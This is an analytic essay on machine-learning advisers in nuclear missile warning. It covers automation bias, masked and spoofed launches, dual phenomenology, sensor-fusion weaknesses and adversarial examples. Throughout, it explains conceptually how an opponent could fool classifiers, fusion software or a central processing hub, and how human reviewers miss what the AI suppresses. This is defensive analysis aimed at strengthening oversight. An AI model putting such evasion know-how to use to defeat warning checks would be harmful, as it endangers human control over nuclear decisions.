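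It also matters who gets the saved time. Suppose the adviser raises its alert 30 seconds earlier. If the confidence report is due four minutes after launch, the officer gains those 30 seconds. If it is due three minutes after the alert, the officer still has three minutes, and the president gets the extra 30 seconds. More time for the president to deliberate is valuable, but it doesn't improve the report.

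Commanders may also use the saved time to do more work. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press reports about AI systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Sources told journalists that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. These reports rely on unnamed sources and concern a different task from nuclear warning, but they describe a realistic way that faster analysis could lead an organisation to check less.

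Some proposals sought to gain time without faster software. After the alarms of June 1980, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged investment in command systems that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond later than "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This would relieve the pressure far more than saving a few seconds of processing. But the United States would have to accept that enemy missiles might land before it responded, which the launch-under-attack option exists to avoid.

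If the short timeline stays, software can help against spoofing only if the officer gets the time it saves and has independent evidence to check during it. Faster processing does not make a missile rise into a radar's view any sooner, so if the satellite alert comes 30 seconds earlier, the officer spends another 30 seconds with only the satellite's evidence. The officer could use that time to check the adviser's output against satellite data that bypass it, which would help if only the adviser had been attacked. If an opponent has deceived the satellite itself, it would be better to save the time until the radars can detect a missile, and let the president wait for the radar data before deciding.

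## Suppressed alerts: whether a human can notice what is missing

A false alert gives the officer a time, a place and a number of missiles to check. In November 1979, officers began to doubt a false alert after only a minute with independent data. During a masked launch, the officer has no such details to check. The adviser issues no alert, but it also issues none when nothing is happening, so the lack of an alert gives the officer no reason to look harder.

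The officer has to search the sensor data unprompted to catch a masked launch, and whether they can do so depends on the display. The table covers cases where the opponent has fooled only the adviser or filter and the original sensor data are correct.

| What the officer sees | Who could notice a masked launch | When |
|---|---|---|
| All the sensor data, with the adviser's comments | The officer | While the engines burn, or later in a replay |
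| Data that a filter has already reduced | The officer, if the filter only ranked the launch low; otherwise someone with the unfiltered data | As above, if anyone looks |
| Alerts only | Nobody at that display | When another crew or a radar reports the missile |

### What missile-warning crews see

Public accounts don't settle which of these displays American crews use. According to the US Department of Defense, the infrared satellites send raw data to the ground, but they also process signals on board and transmit the events they detect. Buckley Space Force Base's website describes how an earlier ground system, Block 10, brought the different infrared satellites together. Crews may not watch the raw data that reach the ground.

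Descriptions of the operations room suggest that software often makes the first detection. In Ayre's description, the first alert arrives and then tracks begin to fill the screens. In the BBC's *Sparring in space*, someone at Buckley shouts "Launch Yemen!" and the rest of the room repeats it. The report does not make clear whether that person recognised the launch in the data or read it from an alert. A US Space Force (2022) directive makes one squadron responsible for "detecting and exploiting infrared data", a phrase that could cover either task.

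The best-known success is just as ambiguous. When Iran fired missiles at American troops at Al-Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, a General Thompson credited the warning officer herself with detecting the launch, according to Asia Times. But her crew had reason to be watching for one, and a crew facing a surprise attack would not. In C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), Colonel Brandon Davenport recalls telling the squadron, after it took over the satellites in October, that Iran was its first concern.

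People further up the chain probably see little except alerts. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss’s Computer Screens Go Dark When Foreign Missile Is Launched* describes in its title how STRATCOM's commander learns of a launch. If nobody below reports one, the commander's screens presumably don't change.

### All the data, with the adviser's comments

A full display gives the officer the best chance of noticing a launch that the adviser misses, because the launch is still on the screen. Mammogram software similarly marks suspicious areas on X-rays that the reader can see in full, so its use provides good evidence of how often experts overlook something that a machine has left unmarked.

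In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They chose cases so that the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, about twice the share in an earlier trial with the same readers. For nine of the missed cancers, the software had put no mark anywhere on the X-rays. The readers recalled these nine patients for further tests in 21 per cent of decisions, while 19 other readers, who worked without the software, did so in 46 per cent. Excluding the cancers that were probably invisible on film narrowed the gap only slightly, to 33 against 54 per cent.

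Alberdi and colleagues added the unaided group only after the first results surprised them, so they did not assign readers to the two groups at random. But the aided group had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so one would have expected it to do better.

The aided readers also had little idea how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found its marks more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting. A warning crew might similarly think an advisory system had improved when some of its alerts were being suppressed.

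More recent software has not removed the problem. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases with AI six weeks later. The median share they detected of the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

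On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. The result may not fully support that advice, because every reader did the AI round second. If the readers had simply become less inclined to recall patients by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy patients.

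The AI also gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100. AuntMinnie shows one normal X-ray on which no mark scored above 35. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, as the absence of marks would. If lowering an alert's score had a similar effect, an opponent might not need to suppress the alert completely.

### Failing to look and failing to act

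When the software doesn't mark a cancer, a reader can miss it by searching less thoroughly, or can see it but dismiss it because they demand stronger evidence before acting without a prompt. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe both errors in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* They also argue that complacency is too simple an explanation, because readers who said they distrusted the software could still be influenced by it.

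Eye tracking supports both explanations. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists using AI looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Taib and colleagues found that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. A drop of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in detection, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and discounted it. If warning officers did the same, giving them the raw data would not be enough, because they would also have to act on evidence that the adviser had ignored.

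In a simulated cockpit, people missed events that were much easier to see than an early tumour. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a symbol while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events such as a gauge entering the red zone, but did not announce six of the 100 events. The aided students missed 2.44 of these six on average, and the unaided students 0.18. The aided students missed these events even though they knew the aid was imperfect and thought it announced only about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

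Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that this result should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it. The aid was worth having as long as its failures were accidental, but an opponent would try to make it fail on the event that mattered most.

Skitka's results also show that a false alert can be at least as dangerous as a missing one. The aided students followed 3.92 of six false instructions on average, although they had been told that the instruments contradicting those instructions were always accurate. But a wrong button press in a simulator has no real consequences, whereas a warning officer would have good reason to hesitate before reporting a nuclear attack. That caution would help against false alerts, but it would not make the officer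 more likely to question the absence of an alert.

People also miss obvious things without any adviser. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules and about 83 per cent of them failed to notice a gorilla that the experimenters had inserted, although it was 48 times larger than an average nodule.

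### Ways to keep the officer looking

One remedy is to delay the adviser's output until the officer has looked at the data. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared searching first and then seeing the computer's marks with seeing the marks from the start. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. But they missed 11 per cent of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, compared with 6 per cent for people who saw the marks from the start.

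It may also help if the adviser gives messages about only some events. In *The message matters*, participants missed more cancers when the computer gave no message or advised against a recall. They relied on the computer more when it gave a message about every image than when it gave messages about only some. A "no launch" message beside every event might therefore be worse than occasional messages.

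Software that withholds some of its outputs seems to help mainly against false alarms. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that ordinary AI advice raised clinicians' false-positive rate from 28 to 44 per cent, while selective advice, in which the AI withheld some of its outputs, lowered it to 21 per cent. Clinicians missed 39 per cent of real cases without AI, 44 per cent with ordinary advice and 46 per cent with selective advice. The uncertainty ranges for these three figures overlap widely, so selective advice may not have increased misses, but nothing suggests that it reduced them.

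None of these remedies solves a basic problem in nuclear warning, which is that an officer watching a continuous stream of data has no case to decide until someone or something picks one out. A mammogram reader, by contrast, has to reach a decision on each patient. The medical experiments therefore apply best to events that reach the officer with a label such as "probably false", and they may underestimate how often officers would overlook a launch that no person or system had flagged. However, a large missile's exhaust may stand out far more clearly than an early tumour, and crews that see launches on every shift know what one looks like.

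### Data that a filter has reduced

An officer with enough time can work down the list and find a launch that the filter ranked low, but can't find one that the filter removed. Someone else would have to examine the unfiltered data, and they would need a reason to do so during the few minutes when the engines burn.

Filtering can still make launches easier to notice, but only those the software lets through. The Harvard psychologist Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. In his example, 0.4 per cent of patients in a screening programme have the disease. If software removed half the cases, all of them healthy, the proportion among the rest would double to 0.8 per cent. Northrop's promised cut from 1,200 false tracks per launch to 240 would make real launches about five times as common among the remaining tracks.

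Masking a large attack is also difficult, because a single missile that gets past the filter may prompt the officer to open the unfiltered data. But if an opponent masked most of the attack, the few missiles left on the display could look like a test, an accident or a software fault. Petrov took a small number of missiles as a sign of error, and an officer who reasoned the same way here would dismiss a real attack.

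### Alerts only

An officer who sees only alerts can't find a masked launch. They might notice if the alerts stopped altogether, since a Buckley crew normally handles at least six missiles a shift, but they wouldn't notice that one launch was missing.

*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* shows why such displays are tempting. Patients swallow a tiny camera, and doctors review its pictures of the bowel. With AI support, doctors missed 18 of 1,550 lesions, compared with 211 in conventional reading. But they recorded only lesions that the AI had flagged. This dependence did little harm because the AI made few errors. If an opponent could choose which event the AI missed, reviewers who worked this way would offer almost no protection.

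### A second person

A second officer at the same display may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid had failed to flag. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow false instructions, but it did not reduce the number of missed events.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides some evidence on the other side. Second readers corrected the first reader's mistakes more often when the first reader was an AI, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high as after a human mistake. But this AI raised more false alarms than human first readers did, so much of the correcting may have been of false alarms, and the result may be weak evidence about missed cancers. The second reader also had a first opinion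 to review on every patient, whereas a colleague in a warning centre would have none to review when no alert appeared.

A crew elsewhere, with its own equipment, has a better chance of noticing a launch that the software at Buckley missed. US Air Forces Central describes a detachment in its region that uses the infrared satellites to warn of missile launches. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* notes that regional warning systems work with considerable autonomy from the central ones in the United States. Such a crew could help only if its software did not share the same weakness and it was watching the area of the launch, and regional crews concentrate on threats to their own region.

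### Can people see the manipulation itself?

An opponent might fool a classifier with changes that leave the launch visible to a person. A full display would then offer real protection, unless the same changes also misled people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images designed to fool several vision models also influenced people who saw them only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, extended the finding to changes that an observer might dismiss as a flaw in the image.

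However, influencing someone's answer is different from hiding an object from them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with fooled networks fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the answer options and for superficial features such as colour. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label adversarial images. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can predict a machine's mistake without making it themselves.

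The experiments used ordinary images and objects rather than infrared data, so they apply only loosely to missile warning. They give no strong reason to think that an input that stops a classifier from raising an alert would also hide the missile from an officer. The greater risk is that the officer never looks at the data, or looks but defers to the classifier.

People do much worse when someone has removed the evidence. In *CT-GAN* (2019), researchers used AI to alter lung scans before three radiologists examined them. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan and did not know that any had been altered. On average, 95.8 per cent of the removals fooled them. Counted by patient, they found cancer in only nine of 90 readings of scans from which it had been removed. A cancer-screening program missed 57 of the 61 removed tumours, so a second algorithm working from the same altered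 scans would have added little protection.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2 to 70 per cent for added tumours, but only to 90 per cent for removed ones. Knowing about the attack helped the radiologists much more with false evidence than with missing evidence, much as training had helped Skitka's crews with false instructions but not with missing alerts.

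Three radiologists are a very small sample, but the result is plausible. A radiologist who suspects a false tumour can examine it, but one who suspects a removal has to examine all the tissue that looks healthy. A warning officer would face the same difficulty if an intruder had erased a launch before the data reached either the adviser or the display. However, the intruder would have to alter a moving scene convincingly, and perhaps the records of several satellites at once.

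### The cost of a late warning

If masking affects only the satellite data, ground radars can still detect the missiles. In Blair's timeline they do so 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so masking would shorten the warning time by 9 to 14 minutes.

Those minutes matter because other steps take up much of the remaining time. Blair allows about nine minutes from the first detection to the end of the president's briefing, and the launch sequence takes about five more. Without masking, the president would have 12 to 15 minutes to decide before the first warheads exploded. If masking delayed the start of the process to minute ten, the president would have three to six minutes. If it delayed the start to minute 15, the president would have one minute at most. Crews would presumably hurry after a late radar detection, so the real loss might be smaller.

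It could also be larger. In 1979, officers rightly doubted NORAD's display because the satellites showed no launches. If masking hid the launches in a real attack, the first radar report would appear to contradict the satellites, and the crew might spend several more minutes suspecting a radar fault. An officer with access to stored satellite data could shorten this delay, because the radar report would provide a time and place to check.

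The delay is most serious for a state that plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. That plan depends on the early minutes, so even a correct warning can come too late. Bomber crews and leaders trying to reach safety would lose the same minutes. Forces that can survive a first strike make the delay less harmful. In the American case, masking could remove the option to launch under attack, but the surviving forces could still retaliate.

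Fear of masking could do harm even if nobody attempts it. Leaders who depend on launching early, and who doubt that they are safe when there is no alert, might decide to act on weaker signs of an attack, which would make them easier to fool with a spoofed one.

In a regional war, a second detection may come too late to help. Thompson told his audience that if the officer had not detected the missiles aimed at Al-Asad and sent a warning, "today we would be talking about dead Americans".

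### Misses that leave no record

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to investigations and repairs, but a missed launch may draw no attention, especially if the missile was a test that hit nothing of value. STRATCOM can count the miss as a "mission failure" only if someone learns of the launch.

Medical studies have the same blind spot. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* looked for bleeding inside the skull in 3,902 scans. Two radiologists and all three programs found no bleeding in 3,517 of them, and the researchers checked only the other 385. In those, they found eight bleeds that both radiologists missed but at least one program caught. A scan with a bleed that all five missed would still be counted as healthy.

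Routine evaluation can also miss the problem. The earlier mammography trial found that the software had no significant effect on readers' average performance. The harm became clear only when Alberdi and colleagues assembled a set of cancers that the software was known to have missed. Warning crews could run a similar test by replaying stored satellite data for launches they knew about from other sources. That would show how often officers overlook launches that the adviser misses by accident, but it would not include any launch an opponent had hidden from every source.

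## What a second, independent sensor can and cannot catch

Defenders of advisory software respond to concerns about both spoofing and masking by pointing to dual phenomenology, the US practice of confirming a missile attack only when both satellites and ground radars detect it. They argue that if software reading satellite data fails, the radars will catch the error even if the officer does not.

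### Independent errors and shared ones

The satellites and the software that processes their data form one channel, and the radars and their software form another. If each channel wrongly reported an attack in one of every 1,000 suspicious events, and the errors were independent, the chance of both channels erring on the same event would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors are wary of assuming independence, because one cause can disable two pumps at once. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a simple correction called the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failure probability into a part that affects only that component and a part, β, whose cause disables every component in the group. If 5 per cent of each channel's errors have a shared cause:

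joint errors = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051, or about 51 in a million

The shared cause accounts for 50 of the 51 joint errors. Halving each channel's error rate would only halve the joint errors, whereas it would cut them to a quarter if the channels erred independently. Adding a third channel with the same shared cause would reduce the total from 51 to 50. If all three channels were fully independent, they would err together once in a billion events.

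The 5 per cent is invented, and reactor experience suggests that a real figure would be hard to find. In 1998 a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump at the Sequoyah plant both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The NRC handbook recommends treating such failures as an uncertainty rather than modelling them explicitly, because there are so few data. It also warns that components from different manufacturers may share a design. Software can cause shared failures too, since software errors can defeat the redundancy that separate hardware provides (NRC, *Branch Technical Position 7-19*).

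### Why an attack has no shared-cause rate

The beta factor measures how often accidents affect both channels, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Suppose an opponent can fool the satellite channel at will but cannot affect the radars. A false confirmation then requires only an accidental radar error on the same event, which has a one in 1,000 chance. The radars still provide useful protection, but a false confirmation is 1,000 times more likely than the one in a million suggested by multiplying the two channels' error rates.

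Now let r be the chance that an opponent who fools the satellite channel can fool the radar channel at the same time. The chance of a false confirmation becomes:

r + (1 − r) × 0.001

If r is 10 per cent, the result is about 10 per cent, and a more accurate radar hardly changes it. r cannot be estimated from accident records, because it depends on what the opponent can reach.

Fooling both sensors from outside would be hard. The opponent would have to produce heat that looks like a launch and, minutes later, radar returns from objects on the path a missile from that launch would follow. The number of objects would also have to match.

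Research on self-driving cars shows that two sensors can agree on something false. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and laser data of 400 recorded street scenes. The perception software accepted 342 of them, or 85.5 per cent, as real cars or pedestrians. This figure combines the effects of the false image and the false laser points, so it is unclear how much the agreement between them mattered. Khan and Hasan simulated the result of a successful deception, but not the equipment needed to produce it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which researchers used a single object to attack camera, laser and radar perception at once.

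A car's sensors sit close together and observe the same object at the same moment. In Khan and Hasan's scenes, that object is 20 to 40 metres away. A warning satellite and a ground radar are thousands of kilometres apart and observe different stages of a missile's flight. The car studies are therefore weak evidence that anyone could fool both with a false missile attack, but they do show that agreement between sensors is good evidence only if it is hard for an attacker to produce.

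### Similar training and attacks that transfer

Two channels can use different physics and still share assumptions. Developers might train a satellite classifier and a radar classifier on the same simulated attacks. If those simulations left out an unusual trajectory, both classifiers could classify a missile on that trajectory as false. Northrop's false-track software also checks features against its missile profiles, and a radar can measure some of those features, such as speed and altitude. If a radar program used the same profiles, both programs could label a missile that matched none of them a false track.

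An attack can also transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. Researchers found more than a decade ago that images altered to fool one classifier often fooled others, including ones with a different design. Transfer matters for nuclear warning because an opponent would presumably have to prepare an attack without a copy of the software.

But these results concern systems that receive the same kind of input. An infrared record that fools one satellite classifier may well fool a backup classifier that reads the same record. It can't fool a radar classifier in the same way, because the radar receives no infrared data. Transfer is therefore a stronger objection to using two algorithms on one sensor than to using two sensors. Transfer becomes a problem for dual phenomenology if both classifiers work on something derived from the raw data, such as an estimated trajectory,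 that the opponent can influence.

Two satellites are also less independent than a satellite and a radar. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction gives regional satellite coverage its top rating only if two infrared sensors can view the whole area. Viewing a missile from two angles helps locate it and may expose a reflection that only one satellite can see, but both satellites would see a real heat source, whether or not it was a missile.

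### One network for both feeds

Using sensors that work on different physical principles offers no protection against an intruder who can alter the data from both. Saltini and colleagues describe centralised processing hubs that receive satellite imagery, radar and other intelligence, where software correlates satellite detections with radar tracks to remove false alarms. The instruction that Hayes examines likewise describes a communications processor that handles incoming sensor events and distributes the correlated results. An intruder with access to such a hub or processor might not need to deceive any sensor.

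Whether that would work depends on which data bypass the hub. In November 1979 the Pentagon and SAC could expose NORAD's false display because they received some sensor data directly. The 2011 instruction describes ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that receive data directly from satellites. Such stations could expose tampering at a central site in the United States, but not a false heat source, because they rely on the same satellites.

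### One score from two sensors

A learned program can also combine the outputs of both sensors into a single verdict, which is called fusion. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, note that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in one sensor, keep working if a sensor fails and speed up detection. Saltini and colleagues expect American strategic warning to use AI-driven fusion to reduce false alarms and confirm threats sooner.

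However, an opponent may need to fool only the program that combines the sensors' data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine a car's camera and radar data, disturbing one sensor at a time in simulation. In the two programs that detect objects, severe motion blur in the camera image cut a standard accuracy score by about 25 per cent, even though the radar data were intact. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points cut the score by less than 3 per cent.

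The programs had two sensors but depended mostly on one. Zhou and colleagues explain that such programs commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. If the camera misses an object, the program may discard the radar evidence of it. Missile warning uses different sensors, and outsiders cannot say how its software weighs them. But an officer could not tell from a score of 97 per cent whether two sensors had detected a missile or one had detected it and the program had largely ignored the other.

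Fusion can also fail when both sensors are accurate. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites an experiment in which laser data that arrived one frame late reduced a fusion program's detection score by 88.5 per cent. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, describes attacks on fusion itself as relatively under-explored, so the small number of published attacks is weak evidence that fusion is safe.

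Richter and Tom see a risk of this kind in China, which has built both infrared satellites and large radars. They argue that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology safeguard and may prefer to reduce false alarms with AI and fused data, which would not slow its response. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published several designs for fused missile detection, but these do not show what crews use. Richter and Tom concede that they cannot judge China's rules with high confidence. They also argue that under time pressure, operators in any country may accept a high-confidence result from fused data instead of checking whether two separate systems agree.

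NORAD's Pathfinder program merges data from more than 300 sensors, previously kept in separate systems, into one picture, which lets operators assess threats faster, according to Mishra and Reiner. A shared picture can still show its sources if each detection is labeled with the sensor that made it. A single score omits that information unless the designers choose to keep it.

### Before the radar can see

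Even two fully independent channels cannot agree before both have had a chance to detect the missile. A ground radar needs a clear line to its target, and the curve of the Earth blocks that line while a distant missile is low. On a smooth Earth of radius R, a radar can see an object at altitude h up to this distance along the ground:

distance = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, so a radar on the ground can see an object 200 kilometres up from about 1,600 kilometres away, and one 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,400. These figures ignore the bending of radio waves and the limits of a particular radar, but they explain why a radar in Alaska or Greenland cannot immediately confirm a launch deep inside Russia.

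On Blair's timeline, a spoof that fools only the satellite channel could last six to 11 minutes after the first confidence report before the absence of radar tracks exposed it. Dual phenomenology therefore limits how long such a spoof lasts but does not prevent it from reaching the president.

Another American system detects nuclear explosions from space. Hayes notes that it provides a separate way to confirm that someone has used a nuclear weapon. This evidence is strong, but it comes only after the first warhead has exploded, which is too late for a president deciding whether to launch under attack.

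A second sensor may also have incomplete coverage. Hayes quotes a colour scale that rates the satellite or radar system green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area. A green radar rating could leave up to a quarter of the area without a second sensor. The problem is worse for cruise missiles and bombers because their infrared signatures are weak compared with a ballistic missile's exhaust, as Richter and Tom point out.

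### Requiring agreement makes masking easier

If a warning system reports an attack only when both channels do, an opponent must fool both to fake an attack but can hide a real one by keeping either channel from detecting it. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, assuming each channel independently gives a false alarm in one of 1,000 quiet events and misses one of 1,000 attacks.

| Rule for reporting an attack | Accidental false reports | Accidental misses | To spoof it, an opponent must fool | To mask an attack, an opponent must fool |
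|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels agree | 1 in a million | About 2 in 1,000 | Both | Either one |
| Either channel is enough | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Either one | Both |
| Any two of three agree | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million | Any two | Any two |

The third rule is a compromise that resembles NORAD's Cold War practice of counting strategic intelligence as a third channel. But an opponent could spoof the system through a single sensor if a crisis had already turned that channel positive, which is when a false report would be most dangerous.

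A warning centre can avoid some of this trade-off by alerting the officer when either channel detects something, but requiring both for high confidence. Masking the satellite channel would then lower the officer's confidence in a later radar detection without hiding it. This works only if people apply the rule that both channels must agree. If software applies it first and removes every detection the other channel hasn't confirmed, the officer will never learn about the radar detection.

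The same software could hide a missile if the radar searched only where a satellite had raised an alert. *New missile defense tech destroys incoming nukes faster*, a Fox News report, quotes a Pentagon official who described missile defence in roughly this way, saying that after a satellite recognises a launch, "we start turning on radar". This is weak evidence because it is one remark by an unnamed official, and it concerns radars that guide a defence rather than warning radars. The first warning radars scanned for missiles rising over the horizon, according to Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*. A radar that keeps scanning without a satellite alert can still find a masked launch.

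### Conditions for relying on a second sensor

The reply is strongest when the satellite and radar data are sent and processed separately until they reach the officer. At least one channel should also work without learned components. An opponent who found a weakness in the learned channel would then need a different method to attack the other, and engineers could inspect its rules directly.

Radar seems the better candidate for the channel without machine learning. Once a missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, so conventional software can calculate where it will land from a few radar measurements. Mishra and Reiner describe existing missile warning as rule-based, so keeping one channel that way may depend more on choosing not to add machine learning than on developing new technology. Crews could have more false tracks to sort as a result. Rule-based radar processing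 can also make errors, as the falling rocket body of October 1979 showed, but they would be less likely to coincide with those of a machine learning system that advises on satellite data.

The officer also has to see both results before any program combines them. Richter and Tom would take separate algorithms for each type of sensor as a sign that a country practises dual phenomenology. Separate algorithms are reasonable evidence of protection against accidents but weaker evidence of protection against attack, since two learned algorithms could share training data or a network. Richter and Tom would also be reassured if fused results played only a supporting role. A display could give them that role by showing the satellite and radar findings first, then the fused score, labelled as a summary of both. Without the label, an officer might mistake the fused score for a third piece of evidence.

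## Explanations, training and the loss of trust

Showing the satellite and radar findings separately helps only if the officer uses them well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display on 240 people who judged whether used cars were fairly priced. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

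People who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7 per cent, against 69.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent, against 41.9). They took agreement between the verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, although here it did not indicate whether the AI was right. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions.

Officers would be right to give weight to agreement between a satellite and a radar. The failure to use disagreement is more worrying, because disagreement would expose a spoof of a single channel. Warning crews, unlike the car buyers, are trained to understand what a conflict between sensors means. Even so, that failure is a reason to keep a firm rule that high confidence requires both channels, instead of relying on the officer to notice a conflict.

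### Explanations

An explanation should expose a bad alert by showing what the software based it on. If the software misclassifies a patch of glare as a launch, the officer can look at the patch and reject the alert.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a trial that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right about 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding the heat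 map recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive.

The heat maps should have made the error easy to catch, because they showed the biased models using irrelevant features such as low bone density. An opponent could avoid leaving such an obvious clue by putting a real heat source in front of a satellite. A heat map would correctly highlight that source, and the explanation would look sound.

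Other trials give little reason to rely on explanations. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled both tutors and members of the public, whether the AI gave only a label, wrote out its reasoning or highlighted text. With only a label, the tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong, and the public on 75.5 per cent. When the AI wrote out its reasoning, the tutors were no longer significantly better than the public.

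In the used-car experiment, explanations improved decisions overall because they led people to follow the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. The share of correct advice that people followed rose from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which may be chance. If both changes are real, explanations would make decisions worse if the AI was right less than about a third of the time. For the separate verdicts, that threshold is about 55 per cent. In an event where an opponent controls the adviser's output, the advice is always wrong.

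An opponent might also influence the explanation. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that people trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers.

*First Impressions* (2026), however, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The reflection may have produced much of the benefit, in which case a warning centre could require it without explanations.

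### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help the officer judge when to be careful. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, alerts scored at 90 per cent are right nine times out of ten. Developers can check calibration only on the data they have, and an opponent's input may be unlike any of it. The score also comes from the same model as the alert, so an input that causes the model to classify a harmless event as a launch may also produce a high score. A high score is therefore not independent evidence that the alert is genuine.

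People are poor at noticing when an AI's confidence scores are misleading. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high.

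| Average confidence shown | How often people adopted the AI's suggestions | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

A difference of only ten points in the score changed how people behaved. The top row, like the mammogram scores, suggests that lowering the score of a real launch might be enough to mask it. But identifying a city is far less serious than assessing an attack, so an officer might examine a low-scored launch more closely than these participants examined a photograph.

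### Judging before seeing the advice

The cancer-search experiment delayed the advice; a stricter version is to hide it until the officer has recorded a judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this order on people who judged legal cases from testimony. When the AI was wrong, judgements made before seeing its assessment were closer to what the testimony indicated than judgements made afterwards. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in one experiment, but a second, larger experiment found no statistically significant benefit.

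The first result is unsurprising, since advice can't mislead people who haven't seen it. The harder problem is that it can still mislead them once they have. The students in the drone experiment also answered before the robot gave its opinion, and they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed.

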